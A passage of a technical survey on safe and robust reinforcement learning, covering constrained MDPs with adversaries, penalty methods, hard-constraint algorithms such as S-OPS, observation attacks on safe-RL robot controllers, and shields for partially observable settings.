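JointSAC's highest violation rate in any of the eleven tasks was 0.03, for the hopper, so at most about 3% of episodes in any task contained a violation. That is very low, but the exact theory guarantees zero. Rao and colleagues acknowledge that using neural networks breaks the strict guarantee.

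Two choices also contributed to these low rates. For each task, Rao and colleagues picked the largest K that caused no violations or instability, which ranged from 200 to 1,200. They also limited the strength of the pushes, because stronger ones led to many violations with every method, including their own.

### Several learners with a shared constraint

When several robots share a constraint, whether one robot's action is safe depends on what the others do. Li and Azizan extend dual policy iteration to such teams. Their model has no opponent, so the guarantee holds only when every robot follows the method and the environment has no disturbances.

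The main difficulty is the number of joint actions. Five robots with ten actions each have 100,000 combinations in every state. Li and Azizan let the robots update one at a time, in random order, while the others' policies stay fixed, which requires only 50 checks. Each robot looks for the action with the highest reward among those that keep the whole team in its safe region, given the others' latest choices. Li and Azizan prove that at least one safe action always exists, so a robot that updates early cannot leave a later one without a safe choice.

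This shortcut makes the safe region smaller. Suppose two robots carry a plank and will drop it unless they turn the same way. Turning left leads to a dead end where they later crash, and turning right is safe. If their safety policies both turn left, neither robot can improve the outcome by turning right alone, so the method may never identify the state as safe. Every state in the region it finds is still safe, and the task policies converge to a generalised Nash equilibrium, in which no robot can increase the team's reward on its own without breaking the shared constraint.

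The deep version, MADAC, controlled three simulated robots whose joints were divided among two to four learners. Over five seeds, it earned much more reward than two earlier safe multi-agent methods, MACPO and MAPPO-Lagrangian. It also generally violated the constraints less, though MAPPO-Lagrangian was about as safe on the cheetah robot.

The cheetah's speed must not exceed 2.5, but early in training, before the safety critic was accurate, MADAC learned to run faster and violated the limit heavily. It slowed down only later in training.

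## Learning the dynamics while an opponent interferes

Any learner that starts without knowing how its environment responds may break its safety limit early in training, as MADAC did. Ganguly, Pandit and Ghosh (2026), in *Optimistic Policy Learning under Pessimistic Adversaries with Regret and Violation Guarantees*, allow some early violations and prove that the average violation shrinks towards zero, even though an opponent acts at every step. Their algorithm, RHC-UCRL, uses a heavy penalty for breaking the limit instead of a safe action set.

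The learner trains for T episodes of H steps, always from the same starting state. The next state depends on the current state, the learner's action, the opponent's action and random noise. The learner knows the reward and cost of each step but has to learn these dynamics. Ganguly and colleagues give the example of a car merging into a busy lane. Other drivers may block an aggressive merge or speed up if the car hesitates. The paper argues that the fixed ranges of a robust MDP cannot represent such reactions, because the reactions depend on the learner's policy.

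### Two worst cases at once

Let R(π, ν) be the expected total reward in an episode when the learner follows policy π and the opponent follows policy ν, and let C(π, ν) be the expected total cost. With a cost limit of d, the problem is:

maximise over π: min over ν of R(π, ν)

subject to: max over ν of C(π, ν) ≤ d.

Ganguly and colleagues set a minimum on a safety score, which is equivalent to setting a maximum on cost. The opponent that reduces the reward most may not be the one that raises the cost most. Suppose a delivery drone has a cost limit of 3 and can choose between two policies. The opponent can send either a headwind, which slows the drone, or a crosswind, which pushes it towards buildings.

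| | Headwind | Crosswind |
|---|---|---|
| Policy A | Reward 3, cost 0 | Reward 10, cost 4 |
| Policy B | Reward 2, cost 0 | Reward 8, cost 2 |

The headwind is worst for reward and the crosswind is worst for cost. Policy A's cost can reach 4, which is over the limit, so the drone should choose B.

### Why the multiplier method fails

The Lagrangian, or multiplier, method subtracts λ · (cost − limit) from the reward, raising the multiplier λ when the cost is above the limit and lowering it when the cost is below. The obvious way to extend the method to include an opponent is to have a single opponent minimise this combined score.

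In the example, suppose λ starts at 1. Policy A scores 3 + 3 = 6 in a headwind and 10 − 1 = 9 in a crosswind, so the opponent sends a headwind. Policy B scores 5 and 9, so its worst score is lower and the learner prefers A. The drone then flies in a headwind at a cost of 0, and because the limit seems easy to meet, the method lowers λ until it reaches 0. The learner keeps the unsafe policy. The opponent never sends the crosswind that would reveal the danger, because a crosswind would raise the learner's reward too much.

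*Robust Lagrangian and Adversarial Policy Gradient for Robust Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Bossens, 2023) trains a single adversary of this kind. An earlier algorithm guarded against the worst case for reward or for cost, but not for the two combined. The new version performed best overall in tests on inventory management and safe navigation. However, guarding against the worst combined score of reward and cost does not limit the worst cost.

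Keeping the two opponents separate fixes the drone example. The scores are then 3 − λ for A and 2 + λ for B, so B scores higher whenever λ is above 0.5. But this makes the problem harder to solve, because the recursions in the earlier constructions rely on one opponent whose move determines both the learner's cost and its next state. *Efficient Policy Optimization in Robust Constrained MDPs with Iteration Complexity Guarantees* (2025) points out that the standard recursion for robust MDPs cannot find the best policy here even when λ is fixed. *Near-Optimal Policy Identification in Robust Constrained Markov Decision Processes via Epigraph Form* (2024) adds that improving the policy in small steps can also fail, because the steps that improve the reward and those that help satisfy the constraint may point in opposite directions.

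Even solving the separated problem might give the wrong answer. Ma, Chen and colleagues (2025) prove this with a two-state example in *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality*. In the first state, the learner can stay or try to leave, and an attempt to leave succeeds with a probability known only to lie in some range. The learner always returns from the second state to the first, and it earns reward only in the first.

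In a similar case, suppose an attempt succeeds with a probability between 0.25 and 1, and the learner must spend at least 10% of its time in the second state. Reward is lowest when every attempt succeeds, but the requirement is hardest to meet when only a quarter do.

| Policy | Worst-case share of time in the first state | Worst-case share of time in the second state |
|---|---|---|
| Never try to leave | 100% | 0% |
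| Try with probability 4/9 | 69% | 10% |
| Always try | 50% | 20% |

The middle policy is the best one that chooses with fixed probabilities. With a multiplier λ on the requirement, the three policies score 1 − 0.1λ, 0.69 and 0.5 + 0.1λ. Whatever λ is, either the first or the last scores at least 0.75, so the middle one never scores highest.

This cannot happen in an ordinary constrained MDP, because the combinations of reward and cost that policies can achieve form a convex set, with no dents in its boundary. In the robust version, each policy has its own worst transitions, and *Robust Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2022) proves that the corresponding set can be non-convex. The learner could fill the dent by tossing a coin at the start to choose between never leaving and always trying, which would earn 75% and still meet the requirement. Ma and colleagues mention earlier work that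 makes the multiplier method exact by considering a different class of policies. They also note that their result does not rule out the method sometimes finding the best policy.

### A penalty that starts at the limit

Ganguly and colleagues replace the multiplier with a rectified penalty, which is zero as long as the cost is within the limit:

maximise over π: min over ν of [ R(π, ν) − λ · max{0, C(π, ν) − d} ].

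Here λ is a large fixed number. With λ = 30, policy A scores 3 in a headwind and 10 − 30 = −20 in a crosswind, so its worst score is −20. Policy B has no penalty in either wind, so its score of 2 is its true worst-case reward. One opponent is now enough, because it gains most by causing a violation if the policy is unsafe and can only reduce the reward if the policy is safe. The multiplier method also gave policies credit for costs below the limit, which made A look good in a headwind.

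The penalty has to be large, with λ above 8 in this example. With λ = 5, policy A scores 3 in a headwind and 5 in a crosswind, so it still beats B. More generally, suppose rewards are never negative and the total reward in an episode is at most R_max. A policy that some opponent can push over the limit by v scores at most R_max − λv, while a safe policy scores at least 0, so the learner can prefer the unsafe policy only if v is at most R_max/λ. If R_max is 100 and λ is 1,000, v is at most 0.1, but no finite λ guarantees that v is zero in every problem.

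### An optimistic learner and a pessimistic opponent

RHC-UCRL uses its data to predict the next state and to estimate how far off the prediction could be. This uncertainty comes from a lack of data and shrinks as data accumulate, unlike the random noise in the dynamics. Suppose the model predicts that a car will stop after 20 metres, but the data are consistent with anything from 17 to 23. An optimistic evaluation of a braking policy may assume 17 metres, and a pessimistic one 23. Both evaluations use a technique called hallucination, which treats the choice of outcome within the range as an extra control in each state.

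The algorithm goes through the following steps:

1. Take as input the starting state, the reward and cost functions, the episode length, the number of episodes, λ and an initial policy for each side.
2. At the start of each episode, reset the system.
3. Play the learner's and the opponent's current policies against each other for H steps, and record every state, action, reward and cost.
4. Update the model and its uncertainty.
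5. Choose the learner's next policy, the one with the highest penalised score against the worst opponent under optimistic predictions.
6. Choose the opponent's next policy, the one that gives that learner the lowest penalised score under pessimistic predictions, and return to step 2.

Optimism makes the learner explore because it treats a policy it knows little about as good until there is evidence to the contrary. By trying the policy, the learner either finds a good one or learns why this one is bad. But the learner is also optimistic about cost, so it treats a policy as safe whenever that is consistent with the data. A robust shield instead forbids any action that might be dangerous given the data.

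The training software controls the opponent in step 6. Curi, Bogunovic and Krause (2021) explain this for RH-UCRL, the unconstrained algorithm on which RHC-UCRL is based, in *Combining Pessimism with Optimism for Robust and Efficient Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning*. Controlling the opponent lets the learner look for the conditions that would be worst for it, but someone has to be able to produce those conditions. To train a car's brakes, for example, engineers would have to be able to change the road surface on demand.

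### What the bounds promise

Regret is the reward lost by learning, compared with the best safe policy π*. If π_t and ν_t are the policies played in episode t, the two totals are:

Regret(T) = Σ [ min over ν of R(π*, ν) − min over ν of R(π_t, ν) ]

Violation(T) = Σ max{0, C(π_t, ν_t) − d}

Ganguly and colleagues prove that, with high probability and up to constant factors,

Regret(T) ≤ (L_r + λ·L_c) · β^H · G^H · H^1.5 · √(T·Γ)

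Violation(T) ≤ L_c · (1 + α) · β^H · G^H · H^1.5 · √(T·Γ).

L_r and L_c measure how sharply reward and cost can change between similar situations, and G does the same for the dynamics and policies. The width of the uncertainty ranges depends on β, and Γ measures how hard the dynamics are to learn. The proof assumes that the true dynamics always lie within the ranges. If β and Γ grow slowly enough, both totals are sublinear: they grow more slowly than the number of episodes, so their averages per episode go to zero.

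The symbol α is the ratio of the violation that the penalty may leave to the model's uncertainty, so it grows as the model improves. The proof sets λ = T^κ for some κ between 0 and 1/2. Apart from slowly growing factors, the regret then grows like T^(1/2 + κ), while the violation left by the penalty adds up to about T^(1 − κ). A larger κ makes the penalty heavier, which reduces violations but weakens the guarantee on reward. At κ = 1/4 both grow like T^(3/4), which for 10,000 episodes is 1,000, compared with 100 for √T.

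The constants in the bounds are enormous. If every measure of sharpness for the dynamics and policies equals 1, G is about 6.9, and G^H is about 255 million for a ten-step episode. The bounds therefore show the trend but don't give a useful estimate of the number of violations. RH-UCRL's bound has the same exponential factor.

A sublinear total also permits a lot of harm early on. If the total violation is at most 10√T, the learner may exceed the limit by 1 in each of the first 100 episodes. After 10,000 episodes the total may be 1,000, an average of 0.1 per episode. The total can keep rising forever, so the bound does not guarantee that the learner ever stops exceeding the limit. The definition is strict in one respect, which is that episodes below the limit do not offset episodes above it. Many earlier papers let them cancel, so a learner that alternated between 1 above and 1 below the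 limit would have a total violation of zero.

### Measured against the opponent actually played

The regret compares how policies perform against the true worst opponent, but the violation includes only the cost against ν_t, the opponent the algorithm chose. In principle, the learner could have no recorded violations and still be unsafe against some other opponent.

If the algorithm solves steps 5 and 6 exactly, the difference between the worst possible violation and the recorded one is limited. Suppose the worst opponent could make the learner's current policy exceed the limit by v. That opponent would lower the pessimistic score to R_max − λv or less, and ν_t, which the algorithm chose to minimize this score, lowers it at least as far. Since rewards are never negative, ν_t must cause a predicted violation of at least v − R_max/λ. The true worst violation is therefore at most the recorded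 one plus R_max/λ plus the model's error. The bound already contains terms of the same kind.

Practical methods such as DRAC use neural networks to search for both policies, and the search may miss the worst opponent. The argument also depends on playing ν_t during training. If a real rival chose the opponent's moves instead, the training data might not include the moves that matter most, and the model's error on them would not shrink.

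### Results on a cart and a pendulum

Ganguly and colleagues tested RHC-UCRL on two standard simulated tasks and compared it with RH-UCRL, which ignores the cost. In CartPole, the learner balances a pole on a cart, and the adversary disturbs the speeds of both. The cost is the cart's distance from the centre, added up over the episode, and the limit is 30. With λ = 30, RHC-UCRL reached a reward of nearly 500 after about 4,000 episodes and stayed below the cost limit. RH-UCRL got slightly less reward, and its cost was always above the limit from about episode 1,000. Staying within the limit did not reduce the reward in this task, perhaps because a cart near the centre is also well placed to keep the pole up.

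In Pendulum, the learner applies a torque to hold a pendulum upright while the adversary disturbs its angle and speed. Each step in which the pendulum's height is below 0.7 costs 1. With λ = 50, RHC-UCRL settled after about 1,000 episodes and kept its cost within the limit. RH-UCRL earned more reward but exceeded the limit throughout the evaluation.

These results show that the penalty works on two small tasks, but RH-UCRL is an easy baseline to beat because nothing in its training discourages cost. A constrained learner trained without an opponent would have been a harder baseline. Ganguly and colleagues also chose λ by hand for each task instead of using the value from the theorem. They leave reducing the violation to zero as a goal for future work.

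### No violation from the first episode

Zero violation is possible against a weaker opponent. In *Learning Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints* (Stradi, Marchesi and colleagues, 2025), the opponent can change the learner's losses (negative rewards) arbitrarily from episode to episode. The transition probabilities and the cost distribution are unknown but fixed, so the opponent cannot make the learner less safe. The paper's algorithm, S-OPS, keeps the expected cost within the limit in every episode with high probability, and its regret grows only like √T.

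To do this, S-OPS must know a strictly safe policy, meaning one whose expected cost is below the limit, and that policy's cost. Stradi and colleagues remark that many applications have one, such as doing nothing. At the start of each episode, S-OPS randomly chooses between this policy and a new one that it wants to try. If the safe policy costs b, the limit is d, and the highest cost that the data allow for the new policy is w, it picks the safe policy with probability

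(w − d) / (w − b)

whenever w is above d, and never otherwise.

Suppose an episode can cost at most 20, the limit is 10 and the safe policy costs 6. In the first episode S-OPS has no data on the new policy, so w is 20 and it plays the safe policy with probability 10/14, or about 71%. The expected cost is then at most 10/14 × 6 + 4/14 × 20, which is 10. Once the data lower w to 12, the probability falls to one third, and when w reaches 10 the learner no longer needs the safe policy. The limit applies to the expected cost before the draw, so an episode that uses the new policy may well cost more than 10.

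The margin d − b determines how fast the learner can explore. If the safe policy's expected cost were 9.5, S-OPS would have to play it with 95% probability in the first episode. If it were exactly 10, S-OPS could never try anything else while w was above the limit. Without a known safe policy, even the first episode might violate the limit, and Stradi and colleagues cite a proof that no algorithm can then both always stay within the limit and have sublinear regret.

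Zuo and Stradi (2026), in *Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints*, reduce the extra regret caused by a small margin. Let m be the margin of the known policy and ρ the largest margin of any policy. The original analysis of S-OPS gave a regret of about √T/m² for margins below 1, and Zuo and Stradi prove that it is only about √T/m. Their own algorithm, MA-OPS, first searches for a policy with a larger margin, using the same random choice to stay within the limit. Once it finds a policy whose margin is certain to be at least ρ/2, it runs S-OPS with that policy. Its regret is about √T/ρ + 1/(mρ). For a million episodes with m = 0.01 and ρ = 0.1, this is 11,000, compared with 100,000 for S-OPS, ignoring constants and logarithms. They also prove that no algorithm that stays within the limit in every episode can improve on this dependence on T, m and ρ, apart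 from logarithmic factors.

Stradi and colleagues give two more algorithms for learners that do not know a safe policy. SV-OPS requires only that some policy meets the limit, and its total violation grows like √T. CV-OPS requires that some policy is strictly safe, and it spends its first episodes finding one before running S-OPS. Its total violation stays below a bound that does not depend on how long it runs but grows like 1/ρ⁴.

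A robust shield also protects the learner from the start of training, even against an opponent that affects the transitions. But it needs a model or a large number of samples collected beforehand.

| Method | What the opponent can change | What the learner needs first | Violation during learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust shield | Transition probabilities, within ranges | Samples of every action, plus the transition graph or a minimum probability | None, if the ranges are right |
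| S-OPS and MA-OPS | Losses | A strictly safe policy and its cost | None, with high probability |
| CV-OPS | Losses | Nothing, but a strictly safe policy must exist | A fixed total |
| SV-OPS | Losses | Nothing, but a safe policy must exist | Grows like √T |
| RHC-UCRL | The next state, through its own actions | The reward and cost functions, and control of the opponent during training | Grows more slowly than T |

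The shield offers no protection during sampling, but it is the better choice when a simulator is available, because violations there do no harm. A robot without a simulator but with a safe fallback, such as standing still, fits the assumptions of S-OPS more closely, as long as no opponent affects its movements. RHC-UCRL suits cases where engineers can create the disturbances themselves and early violations do little harm, as on a test track.

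### Changing constraints and several agents

If the opponent can change the costs themselves, no algorithm can keep both regret and violation sublinear, according to a 2009 result cited by Ding, Wei and colleagues (2023) in *Provably Efficient Generalized Lagrangian Policy Optimization for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. *Best-of-Both-Worlds Policy Optimization for CMDPs with Bandit Feedback* (2024) therefore aims for a violation that grows like √T and a fraction of the best possible reward, roughly ρ/(ρ + H), where ρ is the margin and H is the number of steps per episode. With a margin of 1 and nine steps, that fraction is a tenth. In problems with a single state and one step per round, the best methods guarantee a fraction of ρ/(1 + ρ), according to *Truly Adapting to Adversarial Constraints in Constrained MABs* (2026).

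The 2009 result is that a learner cannot match the policy that was best in hindsight against the opponent's actual moves. RHC-UCRL does not contradict this, because its cost function is fixed, it chooses the opponent's moves itself, and its regret compares worst-case rewards.

Ding and colleagues study two players who compete for reward while sharing a limit, such as a common budget. Each player moves through its own states, which the other cannot affect. The rewards can change arbitrarily, but the quantities being limited come from a fixed distribution. Regret and violation both grow like √T, though here an episode well within the limit can offset one that exceeds it. The guarantee requires both players to use the algorithm, so it does not protect one player from a rival that ignores the shared limit.

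*Robust Constrained Markov Games* (Chang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) combines several agents, cost limits and adversarial uncertainty about the transitions. Chang and colleagues look for a robust and feasible Nash equilibrium, in which the agents' policies keep costs within the limits under the worst transitions and no agent can do better by changing its policy alone. Finding one exactly is intractable, so they solve a relaxed problem and prove that it has a solution. Each agent alternates between running a recursion for the worst transitions and adjusting its multipliers. The method provably finds an exact equilibrium when the relaxation is tight, meaning that it loses nothing. That condition probably excludes many games, since a game with one agent is a robust constrained MDP, where Ma and colleagues showed that multipliers can miss the best policy. Chang and colleagues have tested the method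 only on a grid world.

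## When the opponent changes what the agent sees

An opponent that falsifies the learner's observations, called an attacker, can defeat a shield even if the shield has the correct safe action set for every state. In the three-level water tank, opening the valve raises the level by 1 or 2, and closing it lowers the level by 0 or 1. The only safe action at level 1 is therefore to open the valve, and the only safe action at level 2 is to close it. If the level is 1 but the sensor shows 2, the shield makes the learner close the valve, and the tank may run dry. The tank may also overflow if the sensor shows 1 when the level is 2, because the shield then makes the learner open the valve.

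### Raising the cost or raising the reward

Liu, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations*, study such attacks on policies with a limit on expected cost. At each step, the attacker replaces the true state s with a false one, s̃, in which each measurement differs from the true value by at most ε. The policy chooses an action for s̃, but the action takes effect in s. They define two attackers:

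- The maximum-cost attacker picks the s̃ for which the policy's action has the highest expected future cost in s.
- The maximum-reward attacker picks the s̃ for which the policy's action has the highest expected future reward in s.

An opponent can make a learner exceed its cost limit even while raising its reward. Suppose a robot earns reward for speed and has to obey a speed limit. If the opponent makes its speedometer read too low, the robot accelerates, earns more reward and breaks the limit.

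The same thing happens in general when the limit lowers the reward the agent can earn. Liu and colleagues call a policy "tempting" if it earns more than the best policy that meets the limit. Every tempting policy breaks the limit, because no policy that meets the limit can earn more than the best one. So if an attacker makes the best safe policy earn more than it normally does, the resulting behaviour must break the limit.

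The best safe policy also has an average cost exactly at the limit if the agent can choose between policies at random at the start of each episode. Suppose the limit is 5, a safe policy has a cost of 3 and a reward of 100, and a tempting policy has a cost of 13 and a reward of 200. Using the tempting policy in 20% of episodes raises the average cost to exactly 5 and the average reward to 120. Any attack that raises the average cost at all then violates the limit.

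Liu and colleagues point out that a sharp drop in reward may reveal an attack, because progress on the task is usually easy to monitor. Violations can be hard to detect until something goes badly wrong. *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* (Fan, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a driving simulator. Its strongest attack raised the average number of speeding steps per episode from 0.01 to 11.93, while the reward fell only from 256.5 to 246.7.

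### Attacks on six robot tasks

Liu and colleagues tested a simulated car, drone and four-legged "ant" on two tasks each. In the run task, the robot earns reward for moving fast between two boundaries, but must not cross them or exceed a speed limit. In the circle task, it earns reward for following a circle that extends outside the allowed region. The cost limit was 5 per episode, and ε was 0.05 for the car and 0.025 for the drone and ant. They trained the policies with PPO-Lagrangian, using five random seeds. Each entry in the table gives the average reward, then the average cost.

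| Task | No attack | Maximum-cost attacker | Maximum-reward attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car, run | 561 / 0.2 | 625 / 184.0 | 625 / 184.1 |
| Drone, run | 346 / 0.0 | 340 / 79.0 | 359 / 78.8 |
| Ant, run | 703 / 1.3 | 693 / 65.6 | 714 / 120.7 |
| Car, circle | 447 / 1.3 | 248 / 38.6 | 296 / 89.2 |
| Drone, circle | 707 / 4.6 | 153 / 24.1 | 122 / 20.0 |
| Ant, circle | 187 / 4.5 | 186 / 67.4 | 232 / 80.6 |

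Every policy met the limit without an attack and broke it by a wide margin under both attackers. The maximum-reward attacker raised the reward in four of the six tasks, so an operator watching only the reward would have seen nothing wrong. The reward fell sharply in the circle tasks for the car and the drone, so the attack would have been easier to notice there.

Attacks designed for ordinary reinforcement learning can fail to expose this weakness. Liu and colleagues tested an attacker designed to minimise reward on four tasks. It lowered the reward in all four, but the cost stayed between 0 and 1.2, probably because a robot that moves less is also less likely to break a speed limit or cross a boundary.

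A policy is harder to attack if similar observations lead to similar actions. Suppose a false observation can change the policy's action probabilities by at most Lε, where L measures how sharply the policy reacts. If no step costs more than C, Liu and colleagues prove that a single false observation adds at most

2Lε · (p · C + γ · C / (1 − γ))

to the expected cost, where p is the highest probability of entering an unsafe state in the next step. Their bound for a whole episode is too loose to be useful here. With γ = 0.995, as in the experiments, and Lε = 0.01, it allows an attack to add more than 7,000 · C, although the total discounted cost can never exceed 200 · C.

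### Training against the attackers

As a defence, Liu and colleagues trained the agent on observations falsified by an attacker and gradually increased ε. The next table shows the cost under the maximum-cost attacker, then the maximum-reward attacker.

| Task | Trained against maximum-cost attacker | Trained against maximum-reward attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Car, run | 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.0 / 0.0 |
| Drone, run | 3.0 / 13.5 | 3.6 / 6.6 |
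| Ant, run | 2.2 / 5.3 | 1.0 / 1.6 |
| Car, circle | 1.4 / 9.0 | 2.2 / 1.7 |
| Drone, circle | 0.9 / 11.2 | 6.8 / 2.4 |
| Ant, circle | 1.9 / 9.0 | 5.7 / 3.0 |

The costs were far lower than before, but the training also made the policies more cautious. Without an attack, the reward was lower by about a tenth in the car's run task and by about half in the drone's circle task.

In theory, a policy that meets the limit under the maximum-cost attacker is safe against every attacker with the same ε, because no other attacker can cause a higher cost. The policies trained against that attacker met the limit under it in all six tasks, but exceeded the limit under the maximum-reward attacker in five. The maximum-cost attacker used in these tests was therefore not the worst case. It relied on a neural network's estimates of future cost and on a search that may miss the false observation that raises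 cost the most. Training against such an attacker provides evidence that a policy is robust but does not guarantee it.

Fan and colleagues later tested some of these trained policies with a new attack and an ε of 0.10, two to four times as large as in training. In the car's circle task, the policies trained against the two attackers had costs of about 65 and 67, compared with 97 for an undefended policy. In the drone's run task, their costs were 108 and 210, compared with 66 for the undefended policy. Policies trained with a penalty for reacting differently to false observations did better, and one reduced the car's cost to 0.8, but they earned less reward. Liu and colleagues had found this penalty less effective than training against attackers. Fan and colleagues tested only one policy for each defence and task, so their results do not settle which defence is better.

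### Errors that build up over time

An attacker can also make the errors in the agent's observations consistent from one step to the next. In *TCRL*, Xu, Yao and colleagues (2026) give the example of a slowly brightening light beam aimed at a self-driving car's camera. The car mistakes the glare for a lane marking and keeps steering the same way until it is in the oncoming lane.

In their model, the error p_t may differ from the previous error by at most an amount e_t, which grows with the size of the errors:

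e_t = e_(t−1) + α · |p_(t−1)|

If the allowed change starts at 0.010 and α is 0.1, the error can be 0.010 at first, then 0.021, then 0.034.

TCRL's defence is to estimate how much a policy could cost if an attacker misled it at every later step. Let Ω(s) be the set of actions the policy might take in state s if it saw any state within ε of s. The worst-case cost operator is

Q(s, a) = c(s, a) + γ · Σ P(s′ | s, a) · max over a′ in Ω(s′) of Q(s′, a′).

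This resembles the recursion for worst-case cost-to-go, except that the opponent now chooses among the actions it can make the policy take. Suppose a policy for the four-level tank opens the valve at levels 1 and 2 and closes it at levels 3 and 4, and the sensor may be wrong by one level. At level 3, a reading of 2 would make the policy open the valve, so Ω(3) contains both actions. The operator therefore counts the cost of opening the valve, which may overflow the tank.

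Xu and colleagues prove that applying the operator repeatedly converges to the policy's true worst-case cost. The operator accounts for errors that are correlated over time, such as those that build up gradually, without modeling the correlation explicitly, because it lets the attacker choose any error up to ε at every step.

For a neural network, listing Ω exactly is impractical, so TCRL computes upper and lower bounds on the policy's output and treats every action between them as possible. A second network learns the worst-case cost, and a Lagrangian method keeps this estimate within the limit. (The printed training formula takes a minimum over Ω where the operator takes a maximum, presumably by mistake.)

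TCRL also limits how strongly successive rewards correlate and how quickly the spread of recent rewards can change. These two constraints are meant to stop an attacker from learning to predict the rewards.

Xu and colleagues tested TCRL on run and circle tasks with a ball and a car, using ten random seeds. Their correlated attacker tries to raise the cost and lower the reward. The table shows average costs.

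| Task | Undefended, correlated attacker | Trained against maximum-cost attacker, correlated attacker | TCRL, correlated attacker | Trained against maximum-cost attacker, same attacker | TCRL, maximum-cost attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball, circle | 75.4 | 25.3 | 3.8 | 8.6 | 15.6 |
| Ball, run | 241.5 | 29.3 | 1.6 | 4.6 | 6.6 |
| Car, circle | 2.7 | 2.8 | 2.4 | 2.7 | 7.6 |
| Car, run | 30.8 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.7 |

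TCRL had the lowest cost under the correlated attacker in every task, though the differences were small for the car in the circle task. Without the worst-case cost estimate, its costs rose to between 4.8 and 27.6. Without the two reward constraints, it earned less reward in all four tasks.

However, TCRL did worse under the maximum-cost attacker than the policy trained against that attacker. The operator covers that attacker too, so if the cost limit was about 5, as in Liu and colleagues' tests, the learned estimate must have been below the true worst-case cost in some tasks. The correlated attacker was also not very strong. It was meant to lower the reward, but TCRL earned more reward under its attack than without one.

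### Allowing only what is safe in every possible state

A guarantee is possible without searching for the worst attacker. Let B be the set of all states that the learner might be in, given what it has observed. The shield allows only actions that are safe in every one of them:

A(B) = all actions that belong to A(s) for every s in B.

As long as B contains the true state, every allowed action is in that state's safe action set, so the next state is in the winning region, as with the basic shield. This holds whatever the attacker's aims or methods.

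A(B) may be empty. In the three-level tank, if the sensor may be wrong by one level, a reading of 1 could mean level 1 or 2. Level 1 requires opening the valve and level 2 requires closing it, so no action is safe at both levels and the shield can't allow any.

A larger tank solves this problem. Suppose levels 1 to 5 are safe, and the learner must open the valve at level 1 and close it at levels 4 and 5, while both actions are safe at levels 2 and 3. A reading of 2 could mean level 1, 2 or 3, and opening is safe at all three. A reading of 3 could mean level 2, 3 or 4, and closing is safe at all three. Every other reading also leaves exactly one safe action, so no sequence of one-level errors can make the tank overflow or run dry, but the learner cannot explore because it never has a choice of action.

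A learner that remembers earlier readings regains some of that choice. After a reading of 1, the level must be 1 or 2. The learner opens the valve, and the level is now 2, 3 or 4. If the next reading is 2, it rules out level 4, leaving levels 2 and 3, where both actions are safe. Without the earlier reading, the learner could not have ruled out level 1, where closing is unsafe.

The shield also has to plan ahead. In the tank with four safe levels, suppose the learner knows that the level is 2 or 3. Closing the valve is safe at both levels, but afterwards the level may be 1, 2 or 3, and a reading of 2 rules out none of them. Level 1 requires opening the valve and level 3 requires closing it, so no action is safe at all three levels. To avoid this, the shield can run the deletion algorithm on sets of possible states instead of single states. It deletes a set if every action might break the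 rules or lead to a set it has already deleted. In this tank it deletes every set, which proves that no policy can guarantee safety with such a sensor, even when the starting level is known exactly.

### Shields that track the possible states

Carr, Jansen and colleagues, in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability*, build shields of this kind for partially observable Markov decision processes (POMDPs), in which the learner receives observations that may not identify the state. After action a and observation z, the new set of possible states is

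B′ = all s′ that can follow some s in B under a and can produce z.

This update requires knowing which transitions and observations are possible, but not how likely they are. The shield allows an action only if the learner can still meet the specification from every set that might result. To account for an attacker, the designer would have to list every observation the attacker could produce in each state.

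A shield that only avoids bad states may eventually block every action. Carr and colleagues therefore also require that the learner can still reach its goal with probability 1, which keeps it out of dead ends. This works only if the learner keeps trying all the allowed actions. The guarantee of reaching the goal relies on chance, so it may not hold against an attacker that chooses the observations.

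They tested the shields on six grid tasks, such as avoiding moving robots or reaching a goal before running out of fuel. Computing each shield took at most a few minutes. They trained a learner for 5,000 episodes with REINFORCE, a standard learning algorithm. The table shows the number of episodes with a violation, averaged over the six tasks.

| Setting | During learning | After learning |
|---|---|---|
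| No shield | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Shield | 0 | 0 |
| Shield switched off suddenly after 1,000 episodes | 1,867 | 502 |
| Shield phased out gradually after 1,000 episodes | 27 | 5 |

The zeros follow from the proof. The last row is more surprising, because it shows that an agent can learn to avoid most, but not all, of the violations that the shield prevents. Giving the agent the set of possible states without a shield sped up learning in some tasks but did not prevent violations.

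The shield often sped up learning too. In one task, a learner acting at random crashed after about 12 steps without a shield, but with one it reached the goal after about 47. The shield helped less in a task called Evade, where a random learner reached the goal in about 1% of episodes without a shield and 8% with one. The learner in that task can scan its surroundings to narrow down the possible states, and it did so at one point when the shield blocked moves south and east.

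The main obstacle is the number of sets of states. A model with 20 states has more than a million non-empty sets, and each additional state doubles the number. *Compositional Shield Synthesis for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Partial Observability* (Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu, 2025) splits the model into parts and computes a shield for each, which lets it handle environments about a hundred times larger than earlier methods.

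### When almost any mistake is possible

A neural network that recognises states from camera images may occasionally mistake almost any state for any other. The set of possible states then stays large, and the shield may block nearly every action. In *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues (2025) use a smaller set that contains the true state with a chosen probability, such as 95%. They build it with conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses labelled examples to determine how large the set must be. The shield allows an action only if it is safe for every state in the set. If no action is left, the researchers suggest stopping or handing control to a human. In a simulated aircraft taxiing task, this shield made reaching an unsafe state less likely than a shield that treated the network's output as correct.

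*Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro and Mangal, 2026) instead uses labelled data to estimate a range for the probability of each mistake, with the same Clopper–Pearson intervals as the robust shield. The true probabilities may vary within these ranges at every step. The shield tracks how likely each state could be and allows an action if the lowest possible probability that it is safe is at least a chosen threshold.

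Suppose the learner in the three-level tank knows that the level is 1 or 2, and that the probability of level 1 is between 0.01 and 0.04. No action is safe at both levels. But closing the valve is safe at level 2, which has probability at least 0.96, so a shield with a threshold of 0.95 allows it.

In four case studies, this approach and its variants improved safety over earlier methods. The version with a proof was too slow for the largest models. A faster version based on sampling could handle larger models but has no proof.

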